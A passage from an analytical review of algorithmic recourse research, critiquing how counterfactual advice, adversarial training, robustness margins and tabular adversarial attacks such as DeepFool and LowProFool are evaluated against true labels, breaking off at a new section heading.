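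DiCE may have benefited in the same way, since its original loss function also moves people past the model's threshold. Leemann and colleagues generated two counterfactuals per person and picked one at random, which may not have been the closer one. They name SCFE and Actionable Recourse, but not DiCE, as the lower-cost recourse methods.

The simulated experts also tend to favour long steps. In the example with nine customers, the same five customers decide every case with an income above 0.3, by a vote of four to one for approval. The simulated experts would therefore approve an income of 50 as readily as an income of 1. A human reviewer might question an income of 50, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labels any row, however far it lies from the data.

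Some searches may also have failed to flip the model's prediction, which would lower a method's share without making its advice adversarial. In *CARLA*, a benchmark of 11 recourse methods, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) applied Wachter and colleagues' method to a neural network trained on COMPAS. The method flipped only 66% of the predictions, while DiCE flipped all of them. Actionable Recourse requires a linear model, so they approximated the network with one around each person, and the method flipped 53% of the predictions. Leemann and colleagues don't explain how they ran Actionable Recourse on their networks.

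### Changing the cost function

To test whether costs can steer a search towards relevant features, Leemann and colleagues compared four ways of weighting the squared change in each feature:

- equal weights, which give the usual squared length
- the weights that their theorem recommends for NADV₂
- the squared gradient of the model, which makes it cheap to change features that hardly affect the score
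- the inverse of the squared gradient, which makes those features expensive to change

The gradient of a linear model is its weights. For the loan applicant, squared-gradient costs produce a change of (0.5, 1.25), mostly in pets, and she needs eight retries to become creditworthy. The inverse costs produce a change of (0.975, 0.062), and she needs one retry. With equal costs, she needs two.

On the real tables, the differences were much smaller. The theorem's weights usually did best and the squared gradient did worst, but the differences weren't statistically significant for DiCE on Admission. The theorem's weights also didn't improve Carlini–Wagner on German Credit and HELOC. The comparison excludes DeepFool and Actionable Recourse because they don't easily accept arbitrary cost functions.

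The effect may be small because several methods respond only weakly to the size of a cost. Standard PGD, for instance, uses only the sign of each feature's gradient, so a higher cost makes no difference until it reverses that sign.

The results also don't rule out that better information about which features matter would have a large effect. The weights came from the model's gradients, so any errors in the model about relevance carried over to them. Setting an infinite cost on every feature that the experts ignore would have restricted the search to relevant features. Comparing that with the gradient-based costs would show whether cost functions are weak in general or gradients are a poor guide to relevance.

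### Noisier labels

Leemann and colleagues next asked whether a more accurate model gives less adversarial recourse. They trained one model on the usual labels and another after flipping a random 25% of them. Both were logistic regressions, so that the noise couldn't produce a jagged decision boundary. With the flipped labels, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but people needed more retries to get non-adversarial recourse. The trend was stable across datasets and methods.

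The small loss of accuracy surprised them, and they attribute it to noise already in the data. Another reason is that, with unlimited data, flipping a quarter of the labels at random would not move the boundary between good and bad. If a row has a probability p of a good label, the flips change this to 0.25 + 0.5p. A probability of 90% becomes 70%, and 10% becomes 30%, but 50% stays at 50%.

With limited data, the extra noise makes the estimated weights less certain and can tilt the boundary. As in the loan example, a tilt that hardly affects accuracy can still spoil nearly every recommendation.

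The fixed settings could have added to the effect. Flipping a quarter of the labels roughly halves a logistic regression's score near the boundary, even if the boundary doesn't move. In the loan example, halving both weights doesn't change whom the model accepts, but it makes the advice from both methods worse. SCFE with λ = 0.1 raises the applicant's income by 0.641 instead of 0.794, and she needs five retries instead of three. Carlini–Wagner with c = 1 stops at (0.5, 0.2), and she needs eight retries instead of two.

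Such a change of scale doesn't affect DeepFool, or PGD without its distance penalty. Since the trend held across methods, scale probably isn't the whole explanation. A comparison at equal distances would show how much of the trend remains.

### Adversarial training

The last change to the model was adversarial training, with perturbations of up to 0.2 in every feature. Leemann and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so the limit for these is a fifth of a standard deviation. The share of non-adversarial recourse rose substantially on Admission. The improvement was smaller on the other three datasets, though still visible for most methods.

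In a linear model, the worst perturbation of this size shifts the score by 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. The loan model's weights are 1 and 0.4, so the shift is 0.28, of which pets account for 0.08. Adversarial training penalizes every weight, so it may remove a feature that adds little to accuracy. If it has a similar effect on a neural network, it would reduce the influence of weak irrelevant features. But a feature that strongly predicts the label could keep its influence, whether or not it is causally relevant.

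The training also assumes that a shift of 0.2 leaves the true label unchanged. An applicant with an income of −0.1 is a bad risk in the two-rule example, but at 0.1 she would be a good one. Adversarial training would teach the model to label her a bad risk at both incomes. Making the model more robust therefore makes it mislabel more people this close to the true boundary.

A robust model may also require a larger change before its prediction flips, which carries people farther towards the experts' boundary. The experiment didn't hold the length of the change constant, so it can't separate this effect from that of a better direction. Leemann and colleagues conclude that an accurate and robust model matters more than the cost function. The results suggest this, but they compare particular interventions of unequal strength, such as corrupting a quarter of the labels and moderately adjusting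 the costs.

### Which features count as relevant

The share of adversarial recourse depends on the list of relevant features, since the experts ignore everything else. Leemann and colleagues chose features that "seemed to be plausible indicators" and had high importance for the decision. The second criterion is partly circular, because search methods tend to change the features that most affect a model's score. If those features also count as relevant because of their importance, much of the advice will look sound simply because of how the list was chosen.

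German Credit shows how much the choice can matter. To explain retries, the paper describes an applicant who keeps increasing her savings until she gets the loan. But savings aren't among the five features that the simulated experts use for German Credit, so saving more would never change their decision. They also ignore the size of the loan, which a loan officer would almost certainly consider.

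People can't change some relevant features. HELOC's expert features include the number of accounts that were ever at least 60 or 90 days overdue, and nobody can undo an old missed payment. COMPAS includes age and prior offences. The paper calls the experts' features "actionable" and mentions no restrictions on changing them, so some of the recourse that convinced the experts may be impossible to follow.

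A more serious problem on COMPAS is that one of the three expert features, two_year_recid (defined in R Project documentation as rearrest within two years), is usually the outcome to predict. For example, it is the default label in AIF360's *CompasDataset*, which loads the data for fairness research.

Leemann and colleagues don't make clear which label they used. They mention both the COMPAS risk score and reoffending, and write that they kept features relevant for predicting reoffending within two years. If the label was reoffending, the model's inputs included the correct answer. If it was the risk score, as in the appendix of the *CARLA* benchmark, the experts relied on events after the defendant was scored. A court couldn't use the feature in either case when making its decision.

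In the adversarial training experiment on COMPAS, every counterfactual from Carlini–Wagner was non-adversarial without any retries. Leemann and colleagues infer that the method isn't an effective attack there and behaves like a recourse method. A simpler explanation is possible. The inputs included a column for reoffending, which is the label or something close to it, and the experts also used that column. If the model relied mainly on this column, changing it was the easiest way to flip the prediction and would also have changed the true label.

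Carlini–Wagner restricts every feature to values between 0 and 1, which may also have contributed, because standardised features average 0 and have many negative values. If the code enforced this restriction, the attack would have raised every below-average value to at least the average, whether or not this helped to flip the prediction.

Admission may have a similar timing problem. The paper describes its features as collected before students entered law school, but the column first_pf, which has no official description, probably records whether a student passed the bar exam at the first attempt. Students take that exam after law school, while the label is whether their first-year grades were above the median. If so, the experts predict first-year grades partly from an exam that students took years later. The clear benefit of adversarial training on Admission and the perfect result on COMPAS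 are therefore less informative than the results on German Credit and HELOC, where none of the experts' features has this problem.

### How well a classifier replaces a person

Work with text provides direct evidence on simulated judges. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models rewrite news items, film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the correct label would change. They then had 15 models, some of them the same as the rewriting models, judge whether the label had changed, and asked 90 people to label a sample of the rewritten texts. Even the best judge models differed from the people by 22.78% on average in how often they found a changed label.

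A judge model's accuracy on ordinary texts was a poor predictor of its agreement with people. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset were among the most accurate classifiers, but they were often among the worst judges of rewritten texts. Wang and colleagues found that the models that agreed most closely with people had no such fine-tuning and were unrelated to the model that wrote the texts. For the pairs of sentences, people judged that every rewritten example in the sample had a new label, while the share found by the judge models was 14 to 62 percentage points lower. For film reviews, the models usually found more label changes than people did.

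The simulated loan experts and the model they judge also come from the same dataset, and the model learned from the experts' labels, so they probably agree more often than a bank's model and its staff would. But the comparison with text has limits, because anyone can judge whether a film review is positive, while a loan officer can't tell from an application whether the applicant will repay. Even the people in the text study agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

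Replacing one simulated judge with another can also change the result. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a test in which six independently trained classifiers checked the same altered X-rays for fluid around the lungs. For one method, the share of images with a changed diagnosis ranged from 62.7% to 76.6%, depending on the classifier. Each classifier used its own best threshold, so the range doesn't simply reflect different cut-offs.

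A difference of 14 points could exceed the gap between two recourse methods. The ranking would still hold if each judge were equally strict with all the methods. Leemann and colleagues describe only one kind of expert, with five neighbours and one list of features per dataset. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of neighbours, different reserved cases and another type of classifier would show whether the ranking depends on these choices.

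### What a retry leaves out

The retry measure is useful because it distinguishes advice that falls slightly short from advice that wouldn't work even if the change were larger. A single test of the first counterfactual would rate "earn a little more" and "get three pets" as equally bad if neither convinced the experts. But the measure assumes that a second application differs from the first only in the size of the recommended change.

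HELOC is a simple counterexample, because applying for credit usually causes an inquiry, and the number of inquiries in the last six months is one of the experts' features. Someone who applies six times in a short period would look worse on this feature each time. In the experiment, however, this number changes only if the recourse method changes it.

A person's unrecorded circumstances may also change between applications. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise existing methods for assuming that these circumstances stay fixed. They model recourse as repeated decisions about the same person, where some of these circumstances carry over and others change. Researchers can estimate how much carries over if they have records of the same people before and after they acted, but the four public tables contain no such records.

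The standard for acceptance may change too. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulated many people acting on recourse over time while competing for limited resources. Recourse was reliable only under very specific conditions. If a law school has a fixed number of places and many applicants follow the same advice, a profile that would have been accepted last year may now be rejected. The simulated experts apply the same standard at every retry, so they can't reproduce this change.

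### A test with real reviewers

A better comparison would scale each method's recommendations to several common lengths, ask loan officers to judge the resulting applications, and report the approval rate at each length. If PGD still did best, the direction of its recommendations would explain its advantage. If the advantage disappeared, the simpler lesson would be that people should go farther than the model requires. Testing random changes of the same lengths would show how much of the success comes from distance alone.

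The reviewers should not see the model's score or which method produced each application. They should also judge unaltered applications that the model accepts. If they agree with the model on 90% of those but only 60% of the counterfactuals, the search is leading people towards the model's errors. If the two rates are about equal, the counterfactuals are no worse than the model's ordinary decisions. The study would need about 360 applications per method to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70% with the usual power of 80%.

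Real reviewers could catch combinations that a nearest-neighbour vote misses, such as an employment history longer than the applicant's adult life. They could also consider factors that nobody had listed as relevant features. But they would still only be judging whether applicants would repay, so the study would measure whether advice convinces experts, which is the problem Leemann and colleagues set out to solve.

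The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2024, and as of December 2026 its experiments appear to have no published replication or direct follow-up. Leemann and colleagues link to their datasets but not to their code. Ahmed and colleagues classify attempts to reproduce recourse research by whether the original code and data are available. With only the data, another team can write its own implementation and test whether the main claims hold. Because Leemann and colleagues show the shares only as curves, that team could check the rankings more easily than the exact numbers.

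## Experiments that change the model or add a safety margin

Leemann and colleagues used adversarial training and compared the resulting advice with true labels, but the labels were simulated. Other researchers have retrained models or pushed recourse past the decision boundary without making this comparison. They measured proxies: how far people have to move, whether a model accepts them, and how closely they then resemble real cases.

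### Adversarial training on a table

Adversarial training usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the change within ε of each training row that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the changed rows. With tabular data, the developer must first put the columns on a common scale, and a small change to a category such as housing type has no clear meaning. In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) left the categorical columns out of the Adult dataset, partly to make attacks easier to approximate.

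Adversarial training penalises large weights, so it should remove misleading flips like the one from HELOC's two nearly identical inquiry columns, whose difference adds little to accuracy. It would also remove the weight on pets, but only if pets predict repayment weakly enough. Suppose a logistic regression uses one standardised feature, and half the customers repaid. Setting the derivative of the worst-case loss to zero shows that the feature gets a weight only if its correlation with the label exceeds ε. At ε = 0.2, a feature with a chance correlation of 0.1 would get no weight, but one with a correlation of 0.4 would, even if pets are only a proxy for a stable home. A genuine cause of repayment would also get no weight if its correlation were below 0.2.

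### The price of a robust model

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured how adversarial training affects recourse. The paper appears to be a later version of their *On the Impact of Adversarially Robust Models on Algorithmic Recourse*. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS with eight values of ε from 0 to 0.3, then searched for recourse with SCFE, C-CHVAE and other methods. As ε grew, recourse required larger changes to the input, and validity, the share of searches that succeeded, fell. On average, it reached zero for ε above 0.2. The pattern held in a further test on Adult with deeper and wider networks.

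Validity can be zero for reasons other than the quality of the remaining advice. If ε exceeds every feature's correlation with the label, a logistic regression trained on balanced classes gives all features a weight of zero. It then makes the same prediction for everyone, so no recourse exists. The searches also had limited resources, so some may have stopped before finding a change that would have flipped the prediction.

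Krishna and colleagues also derive bounds on how much the cost can change. Their bound for SCFE on linear models uses the version of the formula without the factor 1/λ, so the proof works only for λ = 1. The measured costs don't depend on the proof.

A longer step can be an improvement. In the two-rule loan example, DeepFool's step has a length of 0.93 and leaves the applicant a bad risk. If training removed the weight on pets, the shortest step would be to raise her income by 1.0, which is longer but makes her creditworthy. If training also moved the model's threshold to an income of 0.5, she would have to raise her income by 1.5, although she would already be creditworthy after the first 1.0. Both changes to the model lengthen the step, and only the true label distinguishes the useful increase from the unnecessary one.

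Hardy and colleagues question whether the larger changes required for recourse are unavoidable. If a model is robust within ε around every training case, no one in the training data can get recourse with a change smaller than ε, including people who nearly qualified. So they tested two methods that let the robustness radius vary from person to person. Adaptive adversarial training (AAT) enlarges a person's radius when an attack fails and shrinks it when one succeeds. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified cases, up to a maximum distance.

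They trained seven networks on each of three tables: Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 credit records from a 2011 competition. One network had ordinary training, four used a fixed ε between 0.05 and 0.2, one used AAT and one used MMA. For each network, they searched for recourse for 1,000 rejected people. Recourse usually required the largest changes on the fixed-ε networks, which agrees with Krishna and colleagues. AAT led to smaller changes, and MMA led to changes hardly larger than those under ordinary training while still making attacks less successful.

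The studies conflict over whether a robust model has to require larger changes for recourse. Hardy and colleagues call their MMA result unintuitive, with good reason. An attack succeeds when it finds a change within its radius that flips the decision, so under a more robust model such changes must be larger or harder to find for at least some people. These may be mostly people the model accepts. The attacks covered the whole test set, but the recourse searches covered only rejected people, and 93% of the labels in Give Me Some Credit are favourable. If so, MMA protects against changes that would turn an acceptance into a rejection but does little about changes that would wrongly get someone a loan. Reporting attack success separately for accepted and rejected people would settle this.

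Hardy and colleagues write that recourse should represent "true movements towards a desired class", and that advice which only fools the model puts both lender and borrower at risk. To test this, they measured the distance from each counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the desired class. With one search method, Growing Spheres, counterfactuals were closer to those neighbours after adaptive training than after fixed-radius training. This distance measures how plausible a counterfactual is, but not whether someone with those features would repay.

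### Counterfactual training

In each round of counterfactual training, Altmeyer and colleagues' algorithm samples training rows and picks a random target class for each. It then runs a gradient search towards that class for up to a fixed number of steps. A search that reaches the required probability yields a mature counterfactual. The algorithm also saves the farthest point on the search path at which no feature has moved by more than ε, and uses it as an adversarial example. Finally, it draws a real row from the target class for comparison.

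The training loss has four parts:

classification loss + λ₁ · divergence + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · size penalty

The first term is the usual penalty for misclassifying real rows. The adversarial loss applies the same penalty to the saved early points, which keep their original labels. The size penalty stops the scores from growing without limit.

The divergence, which is new, equals the model's score for the mature counterfactual minus its score for the real row from the target class. Reducing it lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real row's, so the model stops giving high scores to inputs that don't look like the target class. Once counterfactuals resemble real rows, the two effects cancel out.

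In the loan example, DeepFool's counterfactual is (−0.138, 0.345). If the algorithm compares it with a customer who repaid and has an income of 0.8 and no pets, the difference between the two rows is (0.938, −0.345). For a linear score, the divergence changes the weights in proportion to this difference. A step of 0.1 times the difference moves the weights from 1 and 0.4 to 1.09 and 0.37, so the model relies less on pets. But if the customer had one pet, the weight on pets would rise to 0.47. The divergence fits the model to the features of people who repaid, whether or not those features made them repay.

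The developer can also mark features that nobody can change, such as age. The algorithm then sets the real row's value for that feature equal to the counterfactual's, so the feature drops out of the comparison. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to that feature. Their proof assumes that the classes are normally distributed with the same diagonal covariance matrix, and that people can change at least one other useful feature.

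They tested the method on four artificial datasets, four real tables and images of digits, using a small neural network and comparing it with the same network after ordinary training. They measured implausibility in two ways. The first is the average distance from a counterfactual to real rows of the target class. The second compares the whole set of counterfactuals with those rows and would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The results for the real tables are:

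| Dataset | Average distance | Difference in distribution | Cost with age protected | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | −10.65% | −63% | −44% | 100% before, 100% after |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | −10.14% | −50% | +18% | 100% before, 72% after |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.65% | −25% | −66% | 100% before, 94% after |
| Adult | −0.19%, not significant | −34% | −4%, not significant | 99% before, 68% after |

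A 10% fall in the first measure may be a bigger improvement than it looks, because real members of a class also differ from each other, so the average distance can't normally fall to zero. For example, if real rows lie 8 units apart on average and counterfactuals lie 10 units from them, a fall to 9 removes half of the excess distance.

Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that Adult showed no improvement on this measure because many of its columns are categorical, which makes it hard to produce enough valid counterfactuals during training. The 34% improvement on the second measure may overstate the benefit, because it covers only valid counterfactuals and nearly a third of the searches on Adult failed after counterfactual training. If the failures were mostly implausible cases, the remaining counterfactuals would look better even if nobody's advice had improved. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that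 longer searches can raise validity, and that the method is meant to remove implausible solutions that require only small changes.

The results for actionability are mixed. On the credit card data, the network's sensitivity to age fell to zero, but the cost of recourse rose by 18%, probably because more plausible changes are larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the cost fell by 66%. Protecting age can't explain that drop, since the network's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

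Robustness improved more consistently. Under two standard attacks that changed features by up to 0.1, the accuracy of ordinary networks sometimes fell almost to zero, while networks with counterfactual training stayed far more accurate. Counterfactual training hardly changed accuracy on unaltered data, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where accuracy dropped substantially.

Altmeyer and colleagues also trained networks with only the adversarial part of the loss. On the real tables, this usually made counterfactuals more plausible, whereas Hardy and colleagues argue that a fixed radius can push them away from real cases. The two studies differ in how they searched for counterfactuals and how they measured distance, and either difference could reverse the result. Hardy and colleagues used Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest input that changes the prediction, so its result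 moves when the boundary moves. Altmeyer and colleagues mainly used ECCCo, which also favours inputs that the model scores as typical of the target class. They measured distance to the target class as a whole, while Hardy and colleagues measured it to the nearest few members.

Counterfactual training uses true labels, because the real rows in the divergence come from customers with known outcomes. But Altmeyer and colleagues didn't determine whether a person with the counterfactual's values would have repaid, so they can't say how many adversarial flips the method removed.

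Small changes and high validity are even weaker evidence when a developer trains the model to produce them. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) does this by adapting adversarial training. It looks for the nearby change that comes closest to acceptance, rather than the one that does the most damage, and trains the model to accept it. More people then have recourse nearby, but if the change it finds is irrelevant to the real outcome, such as getting a pet, the model still learns to reward it.

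### Recourse that survives an update

An applicant may need months to follow advice, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, the first method designed for this problem. ROAR adapts adversarial training to protect the input against worst-case changes to the model, rather than the model against worst-case changes to the input.

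Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, states the aim in a form that covers many kinds of model:

minimise over x':  the largest loss(h(x'), accept) among all models h in H,  with cost(x, x') ≤ B

H is a set of models that the bank might use, and B limits the size of the change the applicant can make. The loss falls as a model's probability of acceptance rises, so the search looks for a change within B that makes the lowest probability across H as high as possible. The models can be of different types, such as neural networks and decision trees. Jabbari's algorithm finds a good change for a weighted mix of the models, gives more weight to those that still reject the applicant, and repeats. In the experiments, a larger B generally improved validity, while more diverse sets of models could reduce it substantially.

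In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) set the margin using an ensemble of 40 models trained on resampled data. They search for the closest input that resembles real cases and receives a high enough average probability of the desired outcome from the ensemble. Raising the required probability moves the counterfactual farther from the decision boundary.

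Until recently, each method's authors tested it on model changes of their own choosing. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, gave all methods the same test. For each of 20 neural networks on four tables, they built 200 changed versions, for example by retraining on resampled data, flipping some labels or starting from different random weights. The table shows some of the results for HELOC, averaged over all kinds of change:

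| Method | Where its margin comes from | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | No margin | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | No margin | 83% | 0.86 |
| ROAR | Worst small change to a local linear model | 93% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | Random small changes to the network's parameters | 95% | 0.36 |
| RNCE | All parameter changes within a small interval | 99% | 0.95 |
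| RobX, strict setting | Stable predictions around the counterfactual | 100% | 1.37 |

The most reliable methods usually required larger changes to the input. A guarantee against one kind of model update also didn't hold for others. On a table of breast tumour measurements, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the network's parameters, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start.

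Kostrzewa and Zięba didn't check the counterfactuals' true labels, but their results imply a minimum number of errors. On the tumour data, only 50% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method kept their new class when the networks were retrained from a new random start. When two models disagree about a case with two possible labels, one of them is wrong. The error rates of the original and retrained networks on these counterfactuals must therefore add up to at least 50%, whereas the original networks' error rate on real test cases was about 3%. This calculation assumes that every altered row has a true label, and it doesn't show which network is wrong. It does show that networks that are nearly always right about real cases can be much less reliable just past the decision boundary.

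### A changed model and a wrong model

Leemann and colleagues suggest that researchers who push recourse past the boundary have implicitly been pursuing non-adversarial recourse. Applying Jabbari's objective to the loan example shows that this is partly right. Suppose the bank might use any of three models, which all give income a weight of 1 but give pets weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a budget of 1.0, measured in a straight line, the best change is (0.981, 0.196). All three models then accept the applicant, and her income becomes −0.019. She is still a bad risk, but much closer to creditworthy than after DeepFool's step. A budget of 1.02 would be enough to make her creditworthy.

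Suppose instead that the models rely mainly on pets, with a weight of 0.4 on income and weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on pets. The same budget gives the change (0.447, 0.894). All three models again accept her, with scores of at least 0.49, but her income rises only to −0.553. She would need a budget of 2.24 to become creditworthy by moving in this direction, compared with 1.0 by raising income alone. If the models gave income no weight, the change would not raise her income, so no margin would be large enough to make her creditworthy.

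In both examples, adding to the set one model that ignores pets solves the problem, and the best change is then to raise income by exactly 1.0. More generally, if every model in the set accepts an input and at least one is right about it, accepting it is correct. A margin against changed models therefore also protects against a mistake in the original model if the set includes a model that doesn't share it. Retraining on new samples may produce such a model if the weight on pets arose by chance, but probably won't if the weight reflects a real correlation.

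Ganesh and colleagues provide the best evidence that safety margins lead to more useful recourse. They prove that, if the models are flexible enough to fit any labels, the share of similarly accurate models that accept an input rises with the probability of a good label there in the training data. In tests on 36 datasets, recourse that stayed valid more often after model updates also tended to lie where good labels outnumbered bad ones. However, those labels come from people who already had these features, so the pattern need not hold for an applicant who acquires them on the bank's advice, for example by buying a pet.

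Ganesh and colleagues also found that robust recourse tends to increase disparities between groups, since the safest regions often reflect the majority. They propose that the bank share the burden by training several models and deploying the one under which the most past advice still works. If each model has a 50% chance of accepting a particular applicant, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten independently drawn models will accept her. This helps the bank keep its promises but doesn't make its advice sound. If it had told people to get pets, for example, it would choose a model that still favours applicants with pets, whether or not pets affect repayment.

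When enough people follow a model's recourse advice, they can cause an update that makes the advice stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that selects software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants could follow advice to be more active by using tools that post changes automatically. Once enough of them do so, activity no longer indicates skill, and a model retrained on the new applicants may ignore it. A safety margin calculated from older data wouldn't cover this change, because every accurate model trained on those data could still reward activity.

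## Security tests: attacks built for tabular models

Security researchers run the same searches with a dishonest applicant in mind. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models. Of the 19 attacks that follow a model's gradient, 13 are adapted from attacks on images. Many of these attacks flip most predictions, but a flipped prediction is wrong only if it differs from the true label of the changed row, which researchers rarely check.

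### What breaks in a table

An attack on an image can change every pixel independently, because all pixels are numbers on the same scale. Table columns have different scales and types, and some depend on others. For example, developers often store a category such as housing type as several columns, with a 1 in the column for the correct type and zeros in the rest. An attack that changes a homeowner's values from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0) produces a row that matches no valid type, and rounding to the nearest valid type undoes the change. A full switch to tenant, (0, 1, 0), has a straight-line length of 1.41, however similar the two types are, so an attack with a small distance limit can't make it.

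Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rules for a changed row. Some features, such as date of birth, must stay fixed (33 of the 53 papers enforce this). Values must have a valid type and range, so a number of loans must be a whole number (38 papers). Related features must agree, so total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt (28 papers). Only 13 papers enforce all three.

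He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, show what happens without such rules. They applied five attacks to five tables, including COMPAS, where their models predicted whether a defendant's risk level was "High" or "Medium-Low". The table shows one row that DeepFool changed, with a repair by hand in the last column:

| Feature | Original | After DeepFool | Repaired |
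|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 18 | 80 |
| Age group | Greater than 45 | Greater than 45 | Greater than 45 |
| Race | Caucasian | Native American | Caucasian |
| Prior offences | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Length of stay | 0 | 799 | 799 |
| Prediction | Medium-Low | High | Not known |

DeepFool's row describes an 18-year-old in the age group over 45. The repair restores the original age and race, which nobody can change at will, so age matches age group again. The model would then have to score the row again, because the repair may have undone the flip. If the prediction were still "High", it could well be correct for a man with 38 prior offences.

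Repairing a sum raises the same question. Suppose an applicant has a mortgage of 100,000 and card debt of 5,000, and an attack lowers her total debt from 105,000 to 100,000 but leaves the parts unchanged. Recomputing the total from the parts restores 105,000 and undoes the attack. Setting card debt to 0 also makes the row valid and keeps the lower total, but the row now describes someone who has paid off her cards and may really be less likely to default.

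A short distance doesn't show that a changed input is an adversarial example either. In an image, it usually means that nobody notices the change and that the picture still shows the same thing. But in an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, changing only an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" probably makes a bank right to reject her. Even so, 34 of the 53 papers use such a distance as part of the attack's objective.

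### A false statement or a real change

Security tests usually count an attack as successful if the prediction for the changed row differs from the original row's label. This assumes that the true label has stayed the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only six papers that considered whether the change affects the true label, and researchers who require an attack to preserve the true label typically don't check afterwards whether it did.

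One way to build it in is to keep each feature within the range observed for the original class. In the two-rule loan example, this works perfectly because no bad risk has an income of 0 or more. In real data, some people with high incomes default, so the range for bad risks would allow almost any income.

Keeping the old label is reasonable if the applicant is lying. Suppose the applicant with an income of −1 and no pets reports an income of 0.2. The bank's model accepts her, but she has to repay the loan from the same income as before, so the bank has made a mistake. If she really raises her income to 0.2, the bank receives an identical row and is right to accept her. Leemann and colleagues attach the true label to the row, so their formula treats both cases as non-adversarial. A security researcher who keeps the old label in effect attaches it to the person and assumes that only her answers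 on the form have changed.

For some tasks the old label is safe whatever happens to the row. An account run by software is still a bot after its owner buys it more likes, and a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent at any amount. Loans and diagnoses are different. One patient in the study by He and colleagues was 24 years old and didn't have diabetes. Three attacks led a logistic regression to predict that she or he did:

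| Version of the row | Glucose | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 30.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 136 | 43.2 |
| DeepFool | 159.5 | 49.0 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 67.1 |

The study's formula counts all three predictions as errors. They would be errors if someone had tampered with a healthy patient's record. But a glucose level of 200 indicates diabetes according to the reference ranges that He and colleagues list, and a doctor would also suspect diabetes in a real patient with the values in the last row. He and colleagues object that some of these values are unrealistic, but they treat this as a reason someone might notice the attack and don't ask whether the prediction has become correct.

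Scoring against the recorded labels also makes the success rates hard to interpret. On COMPAS, DeepFool succeeded against the logistic regression in 79.3% of cases, while the model's accuracy before the attack was 79.6%. The two figures are within three percentage points of each other for all 15 combinations of table and model. DeepFool probably flipped nearly every prediction. When the model had initially been wrong, the flip changed its prediction to the recorded label, and the formula counted this as a failure. If so, DeepFool's reported success rate mostly reflects the original accuracy of the model it attacked.

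### Features that an expert would ignore

LowProFool, the attack in the last row, is an early example of an attack built for tables. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, had in mind a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan. The application has to convince the model and also look credible to an expert, who would check the stated income more carefully than the number of pets. LowProFool therefore looks for the change δ that minimises:

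loss(x + δ, target) + λ · ‖v ⊙ δ‖

The vector v holds an importance weight for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies each change by its feature's weight. A change to an unimportant feature adds little to the second term. The algorithm keeps every value within the range found in the data and returns the least noticeable candidate that flips the prediction.

In the loan example, suppose the expert gives income a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1. Of the changes that reach the bank's threshold, the one with the smallest weighted length is (0.072, 2.321), which is almost entirely in pets. It is 2.5 times as long as DeepFool's step, but its weighted length is less than a third of DeepFool's. After the change, the applicant's income is still −0.928, so the bank would be wrong to accept her.

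Swapping the two weights gives a change of (0.998, 0.005). Her income is then only 0.002 short of creditworthy, and one retry is enough. The formula is the same, but an attacker wants it to penalize changes to relevant features heavily, while a bank that gives recourse should want a light penalty, which is the aim of Leemann and colleagues' cost functions.

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool against neural networks on four credit tables, with 250 test cases each. It flipped 94% of the predictions on German Credit, 86% on Default of Credit Card Clients, 97% on Australian Credit and 94% on loans from Lending Club. DeepFool flipped nearly all of them. On German Credit, LowProFool's changes were larger than DeepFool's before weighting (0.344 against 0.21), but about half as large after it. To handle the tables, they dropped categorical features without a natural order and treated whole numbers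 as continuous.

They also didn't test whether the flipped predictions were wrong. Since LowProFool is designed to leave important features mostly alone, the old labels are easier to defend here than for most attacks. However, no experts took part, and the importance weights were the features' correlations with the label, which can overstate or understate how much a feature matters. If pet owners repay more often because they have stable homes, pet ownership gets a high weight and LowProFool avoids changing it. A feature that affects repayment in a non-linear way may have almost no correlation with it, and LowProFool would then change that feature freely.

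A penalty doesn't rule out large changes to important features either. For the patient without diabetes, LowProFool changed glucose and body mass index far more than the other two attacks did, although these two features had the most influence on the model.

### Costs and profits

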